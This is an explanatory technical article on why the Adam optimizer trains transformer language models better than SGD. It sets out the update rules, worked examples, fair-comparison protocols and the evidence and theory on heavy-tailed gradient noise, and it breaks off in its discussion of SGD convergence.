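# Why Adam outperforms SGD in training transformers: gradient noise and the assumption of independence across iterations

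## Adam, SGD and the gap between them

Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are algorithms for training neural networks. Both adjust a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. SGD uses the same step size for all parameters. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), sets each parameter's step size based on how large its recent gradients have been.

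According to Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto in *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025), until about 2018 researchers used Adam mainly for quick comparisons because SGD was known for better accuracy on new data. But transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, seemed from the start to need Adam when trained on text, and SGD usually ended at a clearly higher loss. Researchers still disagree about why.

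A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over all positions in the training text.

### Batches, gradient estimates and noise

Let θ be the list of all parameters and f(θ) the expected loss. The gradient ∇f(θ) has one entry for each parameter, or coordinate, equal to the slope of the loss when only that parameter changes. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

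An exact gradient would require a pass over the whole dataset at every step. Training therefore uses a batch: B examples picked at random, whose gradients the algorithm averages into a gradient estimate,

g_t = ∇f(θ_t) + noise_t,

where t counts the iterations. Gradient noise is the difference between this estimate and the gradient of the expected loss at the same parameters. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, give the standard result for its size: if the examples are independent, the covariance of the estimate is Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Four times the batch size thus halves the typical noise, provided Σ is finite, which the heavy-tailed models of noise do not assume. In full-batch training, where every step uses the whole dataset, there is no gradient noise.

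### The update rules

Plain SGD subtracts η g_t from the parameters, where η is the learning rate. In practice most people add momentum, a running average of the gradient estimates:

m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) g_t

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η m_t

With β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last ten iterations, and with β = 0.98 roughly the last fifty. Averaging cancels some of the noise, as well as gradients that keep changing sign. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) writes the same method without the factor (1 − β). At a constant learning rate, leaving out this factor only makes the step 1/(1 − β) times longer, but it means learning rates from two papers may not be comparable. From here on, SGD means SGD with momentum unless otherwise stated.

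Adam adds a second running average, of the squared gradient, and treats each coordinate separately:

m_t = β1 m_{t−1} + (1 − β1) g_t

v_t = β2 v_{t−1} + (1 − β2) g_t²

m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β1^t) and v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β2^t)

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Kingma and Ba suggested β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001. The third line is the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, by different factors. After one iteration, m_1 is 0.1 g_1 and v_1 is 0.001 g_1². The correction rescales them to exactly g_1 and g_1². Without it, the first step would be 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. The constant ε prevents division by zero.

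Because Adam divides by √v̂_t, multiplying all of a coordinate's gradients by a positive constant leaves its steps unchanged (ignoring ε), since the constant cancels. The division also means that the step rarely exceeds the learning rate by much. Kingma and Ba found that the worst case is a coordinate whose gradient was zero at every earlier iteration. Its step can reach about 3.2 times the learning rate at their default settings. Otherwise, the ratio m̂_t/√v̂_t is near 1 or −1 when recent gradients agree, and near 0 when they cancel.

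AdamW, the version of Adam commonly used for language models, adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fixed fraction at each step. In SGD, adding a penalty on large parameters to the loss has the same effect. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that in Adam the penalty's gradient would also be divided by √v̂_t, so the penalty would shrink the parameters with the largest gradients least. AdamW avoids this by applying the decay separately.

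Adam reduces to SignSGD when β1 = β2 = 0 and ε = 0, as Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problem*. In that case m_t is g_t and √v_t is |g_t|, so each coordinate moves by the learning rate times g_t/|g_t|, which is 1 or −1. Replacing g_t by its running average gives SignSGD with momentum. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) cautions against conflating the use of signs with the adaptation of each coordinate's step, which is easy to do with the popular methods. M-SVAG, a method examined there, adapts its steps coordinate by coordinate, but its first step is an ordinary gradient step.

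Clipping can be added to either Adam or SGD. Norm clipping sets a threshold c and scales any gradient longer than c down to length c, without changing its direction. Coordinate-wise clipping caps each entry at c in absolute value, which can change the gradient's direction.

### One step with two coordinates

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the first gradient estimate is 10 for one and 0.01 for the other. The table shows the size of each parameter's first step under SGD without momentum, at a learning rate of 0.01, and under Adam, at a learning rate of 0.001.

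| Method | Step where the gradient is 10 | Step where the gradient is 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| SGD, norm clipped to 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |
| SGD, each coordinate clipped to 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Adam | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

Changing SGD's learning rate doesn't change the ratio between the two parameters' steps. A learning rate of 0.1 is needed to move the second parameter by 0.001, and it moves the first parameter by 1.

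Suppose that at the second iteration the large gradient flips to −10 and the small one stays at 0.01. For the first parameter, Adam's m_2 is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which the bias correction turns into −0.53, while √v̂_2 is still 10, so the step shrinks to about 5% of the learning rate. The second parameter again moves by the full 0.001. Adam's steps therefore depend on how consistent a parameter's gradients are and hardly at all on their size.

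Whether that helps depends on the loss. For f = ½(10x² + 0.01y²), starting at x = y = 1, the gradients are 10 and 0.01, although both parameters are at distance 1 from the minimum. SGD without momentum becomes unstable above a learning rate of 0.2, and even just below that it takes about 3,450 steps to bring y within 0.001 of the minimum. SignSGD with a learning rate of 0.001 brings both parameters that close in 1,000 steps. But f = ½(x² + y²) has the same two gradients at x = 10, y = 0.01, and there SGD with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step, while SignSGD at 0.001 takes 10,000. So the sizes of the gradients alone don't determine which method is better. An explanation of Adam's success on transformers must also draw on properties of their losses or of the noise.

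### The size of the gap

The Adam–SGD gap is the difference in final training loss between the best tuned Adam run and the best tuned SGD run. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) measured it on a 50-million-parameter GPT, a transformer that predicts the next token. They trained the model for one pass over one billion tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset, in batches of 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens each. A batch therefore held about 262,000 tokens, and the run took about 3,800 steps.

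The best SGD run ended at a loss of 3.995 and the best Adam run at 3.683, a gap of 0.312, or about 8.5% of Adam's loss. Zhang and colleagues subtract SGD's loss from Adam's, so the gap is −0.312 in their notation. These losses correspond to a geometric mean probability for the correct token of about 1 in 54 with SGD and about 1 in 40 with Adam.

This is a gap at one batch size and one budget of data. With small batches it narrows and can even reverse.

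### What a fair comparison has to match

Poor tuning alone can produce a loss gap larger than 0.312, so the tuning protocol matters. For this model, Zhang and colleagues tried six learning rates and four momentum values per batch size for each algorithm. They tied Adam's β1 and β2 together, so each algorithm had two settings to tune. All other settings were the same for both. The learning rate rose over the first 10% of steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve, norm clipping had a threshold of 1, and there was no weight decay. Neighbouring learning rates on the main grid differed by a factor of ten, so a finer grid could shift either loss somewhat.

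In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took a training recipe that many papers had used as their AdamW baseline for a 100-million-parameter model. Changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast. They concluded that many of the twofold speedups reported for new methods were the result of a weak baseline. Copying settings from one algorithm to another does not solve the problem, since even related methods can need very different values.

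Comparisons between the best-tuned Adam and the best-tuned SGD also depend on which settings are searched. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, pointed out that Adam can approximate SGD with momentum, so with unlimited tuning it should never do worse. When ε is much larger than √v̂_t, Adam's denominator is nearly constant and the per-coordinate scaling disappears. If SGD wins a comparison, Adam must therefore have been tuned over a restricted range of settings. SGD cannot approximate Adam in the same way, because no setting of SGD produces per-coordinate scaling.

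In sweeps on a 160-million-parameter model, Srećković and colleagues found that momentum becomes crucial for both Adam and SGD when batches are large. They used 0.98 for SGD in their longer runs. Results obtained with the customary 0.9 may therefore understate how well SGD can perform.

Wen and colleagues observed that the loss curves of two algorithms can cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run. The algorithm that is ahead halfway through may therefore not finish ahead. The length of warmup, when the learning rate first rises, seems to matter less. Srećković and colleagues varied it between 5% and 20% of training and ruled it out as the cause of their results.

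In the same experiments, SGD diverged at large batch sizes without gradient clipping, but at small batch sizes it did equally well with or without it. A comparison of SGD and Adam that clipped gradients for only one of them would mix up the effect of clipping with the effect of Adam.

Similar care is needed with Lion and Muon, which both now compete with AdamW in large runs. Lion is a relative of SignSGD with momentum, while Muon replaces the averaged gradient of each weight matrix with an approximation to the nearest orthogonal matrix. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) introduced Lion and tested it on language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters. After careful tuning, Wen and colleagues found that Lion was about as fast as AdamW and that Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues nevertheless found that Muon consistently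 beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion parameters, with batches of up to 100 million tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses Muon for most of the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but keeps AdamW for parts such as the token embeddings and the output layer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also switches those two parts to another method, but keeps AdamW for normalization weights, biases and scaling factors.

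### Training loss and generalization

Adam's lower training loss does not guarantee better generalization, which is performance on new data, and for years SGD seemed to generalize better. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, found that Adam and similar methods generalized worse than SGD on several models, even where their training performance was better. They also constructed a classification problem on which SGD makes no test errors and Adam does little better than guessing. Loshchilov and Hutter traced part of Adam's deficit to the way software combined it with weight decay, and their correction cut test error on images by about 15% in relative terms.

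Those image experiments went over the same data many times. Language models usually see most of their training text once, so each batch is new to the model when its loss is computed. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes if you only train* (2024) argues that training in this setting in effect minimizes the test loss, and that there is no reason to expect overfitting. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that validation loss, which is measured on text held out from training, followed the same trend as training loss. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) also reports that changing the optimizer shifts the validation loss by roughly the same amount on every token, whereas changing the training data can alter which tokens the model predicts well. The training loss is therefore a reasonable thing to explain for language models trained in a single pass,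 though the same cannot be assumed when training repeats its data.

### Two candidate explanations

Some explanations attribute the gap to the structure of the gradient noise. The noise may be heavy-tailed, with rare, very large values that cause large errors in SGD's steps. Or its size may differ greatly between coordinates, so SGD's single learning rate has to be low enough for the noisiest coordinates and is too low for the rest. Under either explanation, Adam does better because dividing by √v̂_t adjusts each coordinate's step for the size of its gradients.

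The other explanation is about curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Newton's method corrects the gradient for curvature. When the parameters do not interact, it divides each entry of the gradient by the curvature in that coordinate. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) argues that √v_t can stand in for that curvature, which would make Adam's update approximately a Newton step. The argument assumes, among other conditions, time independence, meaning that gradient estimates at different iterations are approximately independent random variables.

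The two functions above illustrate this second argument. For ½(10x² + 0.01y²) at x = y = 1, Newton's method moves both parameters by 1, and Adam's equal steps point in exactly the same direction. For ½(x² + y²) at x = 10, y = 0.01, Newton's method moves them by 10 and 0.01, so Adam's equal steps are far from Newton's. Adam resembles Newton's method only where large gradients come from high curvature rather than distance from the minimum.

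In the first explanation, gradient noise causes SGD's difficulties. The second depends on noise to keep successive gradient estimates independent, because without fresh noise at each iteration, consecutive gradients are nearly identical when the steps are small.

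## Heavy-tailed gradient noise and whether transformers have it

Noise is heavy-tailed if values far above the typical size are rare but still common enough to affect averages. Such noise sometimes exceeds ten times its typical size, which Gaussian noise practically never does, and one value that large can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. If the gradient noise in transformers is heavy-tailed, the resulting errors in SGD's steps could explain part of Adam's advantage over SGD.

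### The moment condition

The p-th moment of a random variable is the mean of its absolute value raised to the power p. For noise, whose mean is zero, the second moment is the variance. Most theory of SGD assumes that this variance is finite. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, assumed less. They required only that, for some p above 1 and at most 2 and some constant σ,

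E‖g(θ) − ∇f(θ)‖^p ≤ σ^p

at all parameters θ, where g(θ) is the gradient estimate, E the mean over random batches and ‖·‖ the length of a vector. With p = 2 this is the usual bound on the variance. With p < 2 the variance may be infinite, and they call the noise heavy-tailed. A smaller p allows heavier tails. The condition doesn't require them, though, since Gaussian noise satisfies it for every p.

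For example, the noise in one coordinate could have a random sign and a size of 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, with each size a tenth as likely as the one before. The last three columns show how much each size adds to the mean size, the 1.5th moment and the variance.

| Size | Probability | Adds to mean size | Adds to 1.5th moment | Adds to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
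| 4 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 0.009 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 2.30 |
| 64 | 0.0009 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 3.69 |
| 256 | 0.00009 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 5.90 |
| All sizes | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | infinite |

Each entry in the variance column is 1.6 times the one above it, so the sum grows without limit, even though 90% of the values have size 1. The noise therefore meets the condition for p = 1.5 but not for p = 2. Its tail index is about 1.66, which means that only moments of order below this are finite. An estimate of the variance from samples would never settle, because larger samples keep including rarer and larger values.

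### How fast averaging removes the noise

The rule that four times the batch size halves the noise, so that it shrinks as B^(−1/2), fails when the variance is infinite. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, instead rely on inequalities of a type that von Bahr and Esseen proved in 1965. For p between 1 and 2, the p-th moment of a sum of independent, mean-zero variables is at most twice the sum of their p-th moments. If each example's noise has a p-th moment of at most σ^p, then:

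- the p-th moment of the sum over B examples is at most 2Bσ^p;
- dividing the sum by B divides its p-th moment by B^p, which leaves at most 2B^(1−p)σ^p;
- taking the p-th root gives a typical size of at most 2^(1/p) σ B^(−(p−1)/p).

With finite variance, a batch of B = 1,000 multiplies the noise by 1,000^(−1/2), or about 0.032. With p = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3 and the factor is 0.1, leaving out the constant 2^(1/p), which is about 1.6. The same batch therefore removes about 97% of the noise when the variance is finite, but the guaranteed reduction when p = 1.5 is at most 90%. The gap in batch size widens for larger reductions. Cutting the noise by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 examples with finite variance and a million with p = 1.5.

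Averaging works less well here because the largest value in a batch dominates the sum. With the noise in the table, a batch of 1,000 contains about one example of size 64 or more, which adds 0.064 to the average. A batch of 10,000 contains about one of size 256 or more, which adds 0.026. Making the batch ten times larger reduces this contribution by a factor of 2.5, whereas with finite variance the noise in the average would fall by a factor of 3.2.

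Momentum averages gradients over iterations instead of examples, and the bound on the remaining noise has the same exponent. In the proofs of Yu and colleagues, the bound for the running average m_t scales with (1 − β)^((p−1)/p). At β = 0.98, this factor is 0.14 with finite variance (p = 2) and 0.27 with p = 1.5.

Averaging the gradients of many examples also makes the noise approximately Gaussian if its variance is finite, by the central limit theorem. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed to a generalized version of the theorem for infinite variance, in which the sum approaches an α-stable distribution. The parameter α is the distribution's tail index, and α = 2 gives the Gaussian. A larger batch makes such noise smaller but doesn't change its tail index. A useful test for infinite variance is therefore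 to check whether the noise becomes more Gaussian as the batch grows.

### Variation over batches, coordinates and time

The moment condition concerns how the gradient varies across batches when the parameters are fixed. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, illustrate this with a matrix of gradient estimates computed without updating the model, with one row per coordinate and one column per batch. The values along a row show the gradient noise in that coordinate. The values down a column show how much gradients differ between coordinates within a single estimate, and they can have a heavy tail even in full-batch training, where there is no gradient noise.

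A histogram of gradient noise pooled across coordinates can look heavy-tailed even when the noise in every coordinate is Gaussian. Suppose 99% of a model's coordinates have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100. The pooled values have a standard deviation of about 10, and roughly one in 160 of them lies more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. Differences in noise scale between coordinates may still help explain Adam's advantage, but that is a different explanation from rare large values within a coordinate.

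Spikes in the gradient norm during training, such as those in runs of Meta's LLaMA models, can mean either that the batch was unusual or that the expected gradient has grown, since the parameters change between iterations. To tell which, one has to keep the parameters fixed at the point where the spike occurred and compute the gradient on other batches.

### Bounds on the noise and bounds on the gradient

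Some theorems about heavy tails assume E‖g(θ)‖^p ≤ G^p, which bounds the p-th moment of the gradient estimate g(θ) rather than of its noise. Yu and colleagues stress that this is a strictly stronger assumption. The length of an average vector never exceeds the average length, so the bound implies that the expected gradient is no longer than G at any parameters. Even the quadratic f = ½x² violates this, because its slope x grows without limit. If the gradient estimate is x plus noise from a fixed distribution with a finite p-th moment, one bound on the noise's p-th moment holds for every x, but no such bound holds for the estimate's. So a theorem that plain SGD converges under "heavy tails" need not contradict a theorem that it diverges, since the two may assume different bounds.

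A constant bound on the noise can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues show that it may fail for linear regression. For example, suppose a model has one parameter x, and half of the examples have the loss 0.25x² while the other half have 0.75x². Their gradients are 0.5x and 1.5x, and the expected gradient is x, so the noise is ±0.5x. This noise is bounded at any given x, but it grows with |x|, so no single constant bounds it for all x.

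They therefore let the bound grow with the gradient, separately in each coordinate i:

E|g_i − ∇_i f|^p ≤ a_i^p + c_i^p |∇_i f|^p

Here g_i is the gradient of a single example in coordinate i, and a_i and c_i are constants (σ₀ and σ₁ in the paper's notation). Because of the second term, the signal-to-noise ratio need not improve in regions with larger gradients. If c_i is 10 and a_i is negligible, one example's noise can be ten times as large as the gradient. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient requires averaging over about 100 examples if p = 2 and about 1,000 if p = 1.5, ignoring constant factors.

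### Early measurements on image models and BERT

Şimşekli and colleagues wanted to explain why SGD seems to settle in wide minima, and they proposed noise with sudden jumps as a mechanism. Their work was not about Adam. They estimated the tail index for fully connected and convolutional networks on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying network size and batch size, and found heavy tails in every configuration. Larger batches barely changed the index, as one would expect if the variance were infinite. A follow-up, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports the same two findings.

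Their model assumes that the noise in all coordinates is α-stable with the same index and the same scale. A sum of n independent α-stable values is n^(1/α) times as large as a single value, so a sum of 100 is 10 times as large for a Gaussian (α = 2) and about 22 times as large for α = 1.5. One can therefore estimate α by comparing single values with sums, but the estimate is wrong when coordinates have different scales. For the pooled Gaussian coordinates described above, comparing single values with sums of 100 gives an index of about 1.2 instead of 2.

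Xie and colleagues argue that the early evidence for heavy tails described the spread of the gradient over coordinates, not the noise from sampling batches. They tested both on LeNet, a small convolutional network with 62,006 parameters in its CIFAR-10 version. With the parameters held fixed, they computed gradients on 5,000 batches of 100 examples. The gradient sizes across coordinates were consistent with a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size, in 81.8% of the batches, and with a Gaussian in 0.3%. The values of a single coordinate across batches were consistent with a Gaussian for 66.8% of the coordinates and with a power law for none.

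These figures are for a randomly initialized network, but pretrained networks and MNIST gave a similar picture. The Gaussian share also rose with the batch size, contrary to what Şimşekli and colleagues had found and to what infinite variance predicts. (The paper's description of its Gaussian test has the decision rule backwards, with high p-values counting against a Gaussian. The figures in its results table follow the usual rule.)

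Still, the Gaussian description is far from complete. A test at the 5% level should accept about 95% of truly Gaussian coordinates, but it accepted a much smaller share even at a batch size of 1,000. At small batch sizes, many coordinates fitted neither a Gaussian nor a power law. Xie and colleagues also tested a fully connected network and ResNet-18, but no transformer.

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words, with ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. They chose BERT because people usually train it with Adam, and ResNet-50 because people usually train it with SGD. They fixed each model at its initialization, went through the dataset (Wikipedia and books for BERT, ImageNet for ResNet-50) and computed the length of the noise vector for each batch.

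The lengths for ResNet-50 clustered around their mean, much like the sums of squared Gaussians plotted for comparison. Those for BERT had a long tail and looked more like sums of squared α-stable values. The running estimate of the variance settled for ResNet-50, but for BERT it had not settled even as the number of samples approached ten million.

Xie and colleagues' objection does not apply to this result, since only the batch varied between measurements. Gaussian coordinates with unequal variances could make the length of the noise vector vary more, but the variance estimate would still converge. The two groups largely agree about image models. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues reexamined the example from Şimşekli and colleagues and found its noise well concentrated when they treated it as a vector.

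BERT and ResNet-50 differ in their data, architecture and loss, so comparing them cannot show which of these produces BERT's heavy tail. BERT's noise also became steadily more concentrated at later epochs, while ResNet-50's stayed almost the same. If heavy tails make SGD perform worse on BERT, their effect should therefore be strongest early in training.

### Measurements on a GPT

Yu and colleagues made newer measurements on the 124-million-parameter version of nanoGPT, an open-source implementation of GPT-2. They trained it on the web text dataset C4 for 10,000 steps, with batches of 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. At initialization, they plotted the gradient noise in each of several randomly chosen coordinates across different batches. They also made Q–Q plots, which compare the observed values with a Gaussian and give a straight line if the two distributions have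 the same shape. The curves bent away from the line in the direction of heavier tails.

Each Q–Q plot covers a single coordinate, so differences between coordinates cannot cause the bend. This makes the plots better evidence than a pooled estimate of the tail index. But many distributions with finite variance also have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a bend does not distinguish them from noise with p < 2. The value of p comes from the estimator of Şimşekli and colleagues, which assumes α-stable noise.

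They also examined how the noise relates to the gradient. At saved checkpoints, they estimated both from gradients over subsequent iterations, for a randomly chosen coordinate and for whole weight matrices. In an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text, the average size of the noise grew linearly with the size of the gradient. This held at initialization and at step 4,000, and they report the same pattern for all layers. In their later paper on AdamW, Yu and colleagues cite these results as direct support for the bound with the gradient-dependent term.

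Some of this relation could come from the method. An average over a limited number of batches still contains noise, so when the noise is large, the estimated gradient tends to be large too. Estimating the gradient from a second, independent set of batches would remove this effect. The relation also doesn't imply heavy tails. In the regression example above, the noise is exactly proportional to the gradient, yet it takes only two values at any given x. Yu and colleagues attribute the heavy tails to the very uneven frequencies of words.

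### Can a finite dataset produce infinite variance?

It seems that the gradient noise from picking training examples at random cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A training set contains a finite number N of examples, and at given parameters each has a gradient of finite length, so the noise is bounded and all its moments are finite. Oowada and Iiduka (2026) accept this in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, noting that a finite p-th moment and a finite variance are equivalent for a fixed dataset.

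They reply that the equivalence weakens as the dataset grows. If the p-th moment of the noise over a dataset of N examples is M, the variance can be as large as N^(2/p−1) M^(2/p). For p = 1.5, the first factor is N^(1/3), which is 100 for a million examples and 1,000 for a billion. The variance can therefore grow without limit as N increases, even if the p-th moment stays bounded.

They prove that this can happen with a one-parameter model whose loss on an example ξ is log(1 + e^(xξ)). The examples come from a Student's t distribution with between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. At x = 0 the gradient is ξ/2. Any finite dataset drawn from this distribution has finite variance, but both the variance and the largest gradient, which they call G_N, grow to infinity as the dataset size N increases. Moments of order below the number of degrees of freedom stay bounded. Constants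 such as G_N appear in their convergence bounds for Adam, so the bounds get worse with more data. They credit a 2026 paper by Shestakov, Takáč and Gorbunov with the more general result that heavy tails in the data distribution can make the variance grow with dataset size.

The noise from the first table behaves the same way. These are the approximate values for datasets that contain each size as often as its probability suggests:

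| Examples in the dataset | Largest value | 1.5th moment | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 1 million | 4,096 | 3.6 | 39 |
| 1 billion | 262,144 | 4.0 | 163 |

Training in a single pass changes the objection somewhat. Each batch is then a new draw from the source of the text, so the relevant distribution is that of the source, not of a fixed dataset. But a language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum sequence length, so the number of possible sequences is still finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and sequences of 256 tokens, it is about 10^1,200. Each sequence has a finite gradient at given parameters, so infinite variance is always an idealization for such a model.

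A heavy-tailed model can be useful even when the variance is finite. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues had already noted that the variance may be finite but too large to be of practical use, and that their analysis also covers this case. For the billion-example dataset in the table, the standard deviation of about 12.8 gives a bound of 12.8 B^(−1/2) on the noise of an average over B examples, while the 1.5th moment gives about 4.0 B^(−1/3). The second bound is tighter for batches of up to about 1,000 examples, and the variance bound is tighter for larger batches.

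The question for transformers is whether the sample variance of the gradient noise stabilizes at the sample sizes that matter in training. The BERT measurement suggests it does not at initialization, even with millions of samples, and the nanoGPT plots show tails heavier than a Gaussian's in individual coordinates. Neither result establishes p for a language model late in training or shows how much of the tail remains in a batch of several hundred thousand tokens. Measuring the noise in single coordinates of a partly trained model at several batch sizes would help settle both points. If the noise fell as B^(−1/2) over the range used in training, a finite-variance model would be adequate there, however long the tail for single examples. A consistently slower fall would support p < 2.

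## Does Adam's scaling protect against rare large gradients?

A common explanation of Adam's success on language models is that it tolerates heavy-tailed noise better than SGD does. The argument runs as follows:

- The gradient noise in transformers has rare, very large values.
- SGD's step is proportional to the gradient estimate, so one such value can move the parameters very far.
- A limit on the size of each step limits the damage.
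- Adam's step has such a limit, because a large gradient raises √v_t as well as m_t.

The measurements on BERT and nanoGPT support the premise about noise, at least early in training, but don't establish infinite variance. The claims about step sizes follow from arithmetic. It is less clear that limiting each step is enough, since a method can take small steps and still make little progress or drift the wrong way. Most of the theory since 2019 is about this question.

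### The limit on Adam's step

In *Open Problem*, their paper on AdamW, Yu and colleagues derive the limit from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ a_k b_k)² ≤ (Σ a_k²)(Σ b_k²). Leaving out the bias correction, whose effect fades during training, Adam's two averages are sums over all gradient estimates g_k up to iteration t:

m_t = (1 − β1) Σ β1^(t−k) g_k

v_t = (1 − β2) Σ β2^(t−k) g_k²

The proof sets a_k = (β1/√β2)^(t−k) and b_k = (√β2)^(t−k) g_k, so that a_k b_k = β1^(t−k) g_k. Then:

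- Σ b_k² equals v_t/(1 − β2);
- Σ a_k² is a geometric series with ratio β1²/β2, which adds up to at most 1/(1 − β1²/β2) if β1² < β2;
- m_t² is therefore at most (1 − β1)² v_t / ((1 − β2)(1 − β1²/β2)).

Taking square roots gives

|m_t|/√v_t ≤ (1 − β1) / √((1 − β2)(1 − β1²/β2)).

The right-hand side doesn't contain the gradients, so the limit holds for any noise, even noise with infinite variance. With the default β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the limit is about 7.3. *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) describes β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95 as common for large language models, and these values give a limit of about 1.2. When β1 = β2, the limit is exactly 1.

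The earlier figure of 3.2 applies to a coordinate whose previous gradients were all zero. A coordinate can come close to 7.3 if its gradient instead grows by about 11% per iteration for several dozen iterations, so a single outlier has less effect than steady growth.

### One outlier and its aftermath

The table shows step sizes for a coordinate whose gradient estimates are all 1, except for a single 100. Each size is a multiple of the ordinary step, with β1 = 0.9 for Adam and β = 0.9 for SGD with momentum.

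| Iterations after the outlier | SGD, no momentum | SGD with momentum | Adam, β2 = 0.999 | Adam, β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 1.0 |

Momentum spreads the outlier's effect over many iterations but doesn't reduce the total. With or without momentum, SGD travels 99 ordinary steps farther because of the outlier.

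With β2 = 0.999, the outlier raises m_t from 1 to 10.9 and v_t from 1 to about 11, so Adam's step is 10.9/√11, or 3.3. With β2 = 0.95, v_t rises to about 501 and the step is 0.49. The shorter memory offers more protection when the outlier arrives because it gives the newest gradient more weight in v_t.

After the outlier, Adam's steps become too small, because the outlier drops out of m_t within a few dozen iterations but stays in v_t much longer. It contributes more to v_t than the ordinary gradients do for about 2,300 iterations with β2 = 0.999 and about 120 with β2 = 0.95. During that time, once the outlier has left m_t, the steps are less than 71% of their usual size. Over the whole recovery, Adam loses the equivalent of about 1,500 ordinary steps in the first case and about 90 in the second.

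By this count, an outlier of −100 would set SGD back only 101 ordinary steps, fewer than Adam loses at its default settings. But SGD's jump, as long as 100 ordinary steps, may take the parameters to a region where the loss is much higher. Adam's slowdown only delays training, and a higher learning rate can make up for it if outliers occur regularly.

### When the rare values carry the signal

Large gradients sometimes contain most of the information, although the argument treats them as errors. Yu and colleagues prove that they can be informative, using a two-valued noise distribution. For example, let the true gradient be 1, and let the estimate be −1 with probability 0.9 and 19 with probability 0.1. The estimate is correct on average, since −0.9 + 1.9 = 1. But SignSGD without momentum uses only the sign, so it steps in the wrong direction 90% of the time, as does Adam with β1 = β2 = 0.

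Clipping has the same problem if the threshold is too low. At a threshold of 5, the average clipped gradient is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, which has the wrong sign, and the sign is right only if the threshold is above 9.

Averaging before taking the sign solves the problem, since the mean of 100 such estimates is positive about 94% of the time. A limit on the step is therefore useful only with enough averaging, either over examples in a batch or over iterations through momentum, and this averaging converges slowly when the gradient noise has heavy tails.

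### What theory says about plain and clipped SGD

Convergence theorems for neural networks typically bound the average length of the gradient ∇f over T iterations, which is small if the loss is nearly flat at most of the points the method visits. They usually can't guarantee that the method finds the lowest loss. They also assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved.

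For a smooth loss, a step of plain SGD satisfies

f(x − ηg) ≤ f(x) − η ∇f(x)·g + ½Lη²‖g‖².

Here g is the gradient estimate. The last term accounts for overshooting. If the noise has infinite variance, this term has an infinite mean, no matter how small η is.

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues use this to construct an example where SGD fails. On f = ½x², SGD's update is x_{k+1} = (1 − η_k)x_k − η_k × noise. The mean square of x_{k+1}, which is also the gradient at that point, is at least η_k² times the mean square of the noise. The noise has an infinite mean square, so the gradient does too, for any positive learning rates chosen without looking at the gradients.

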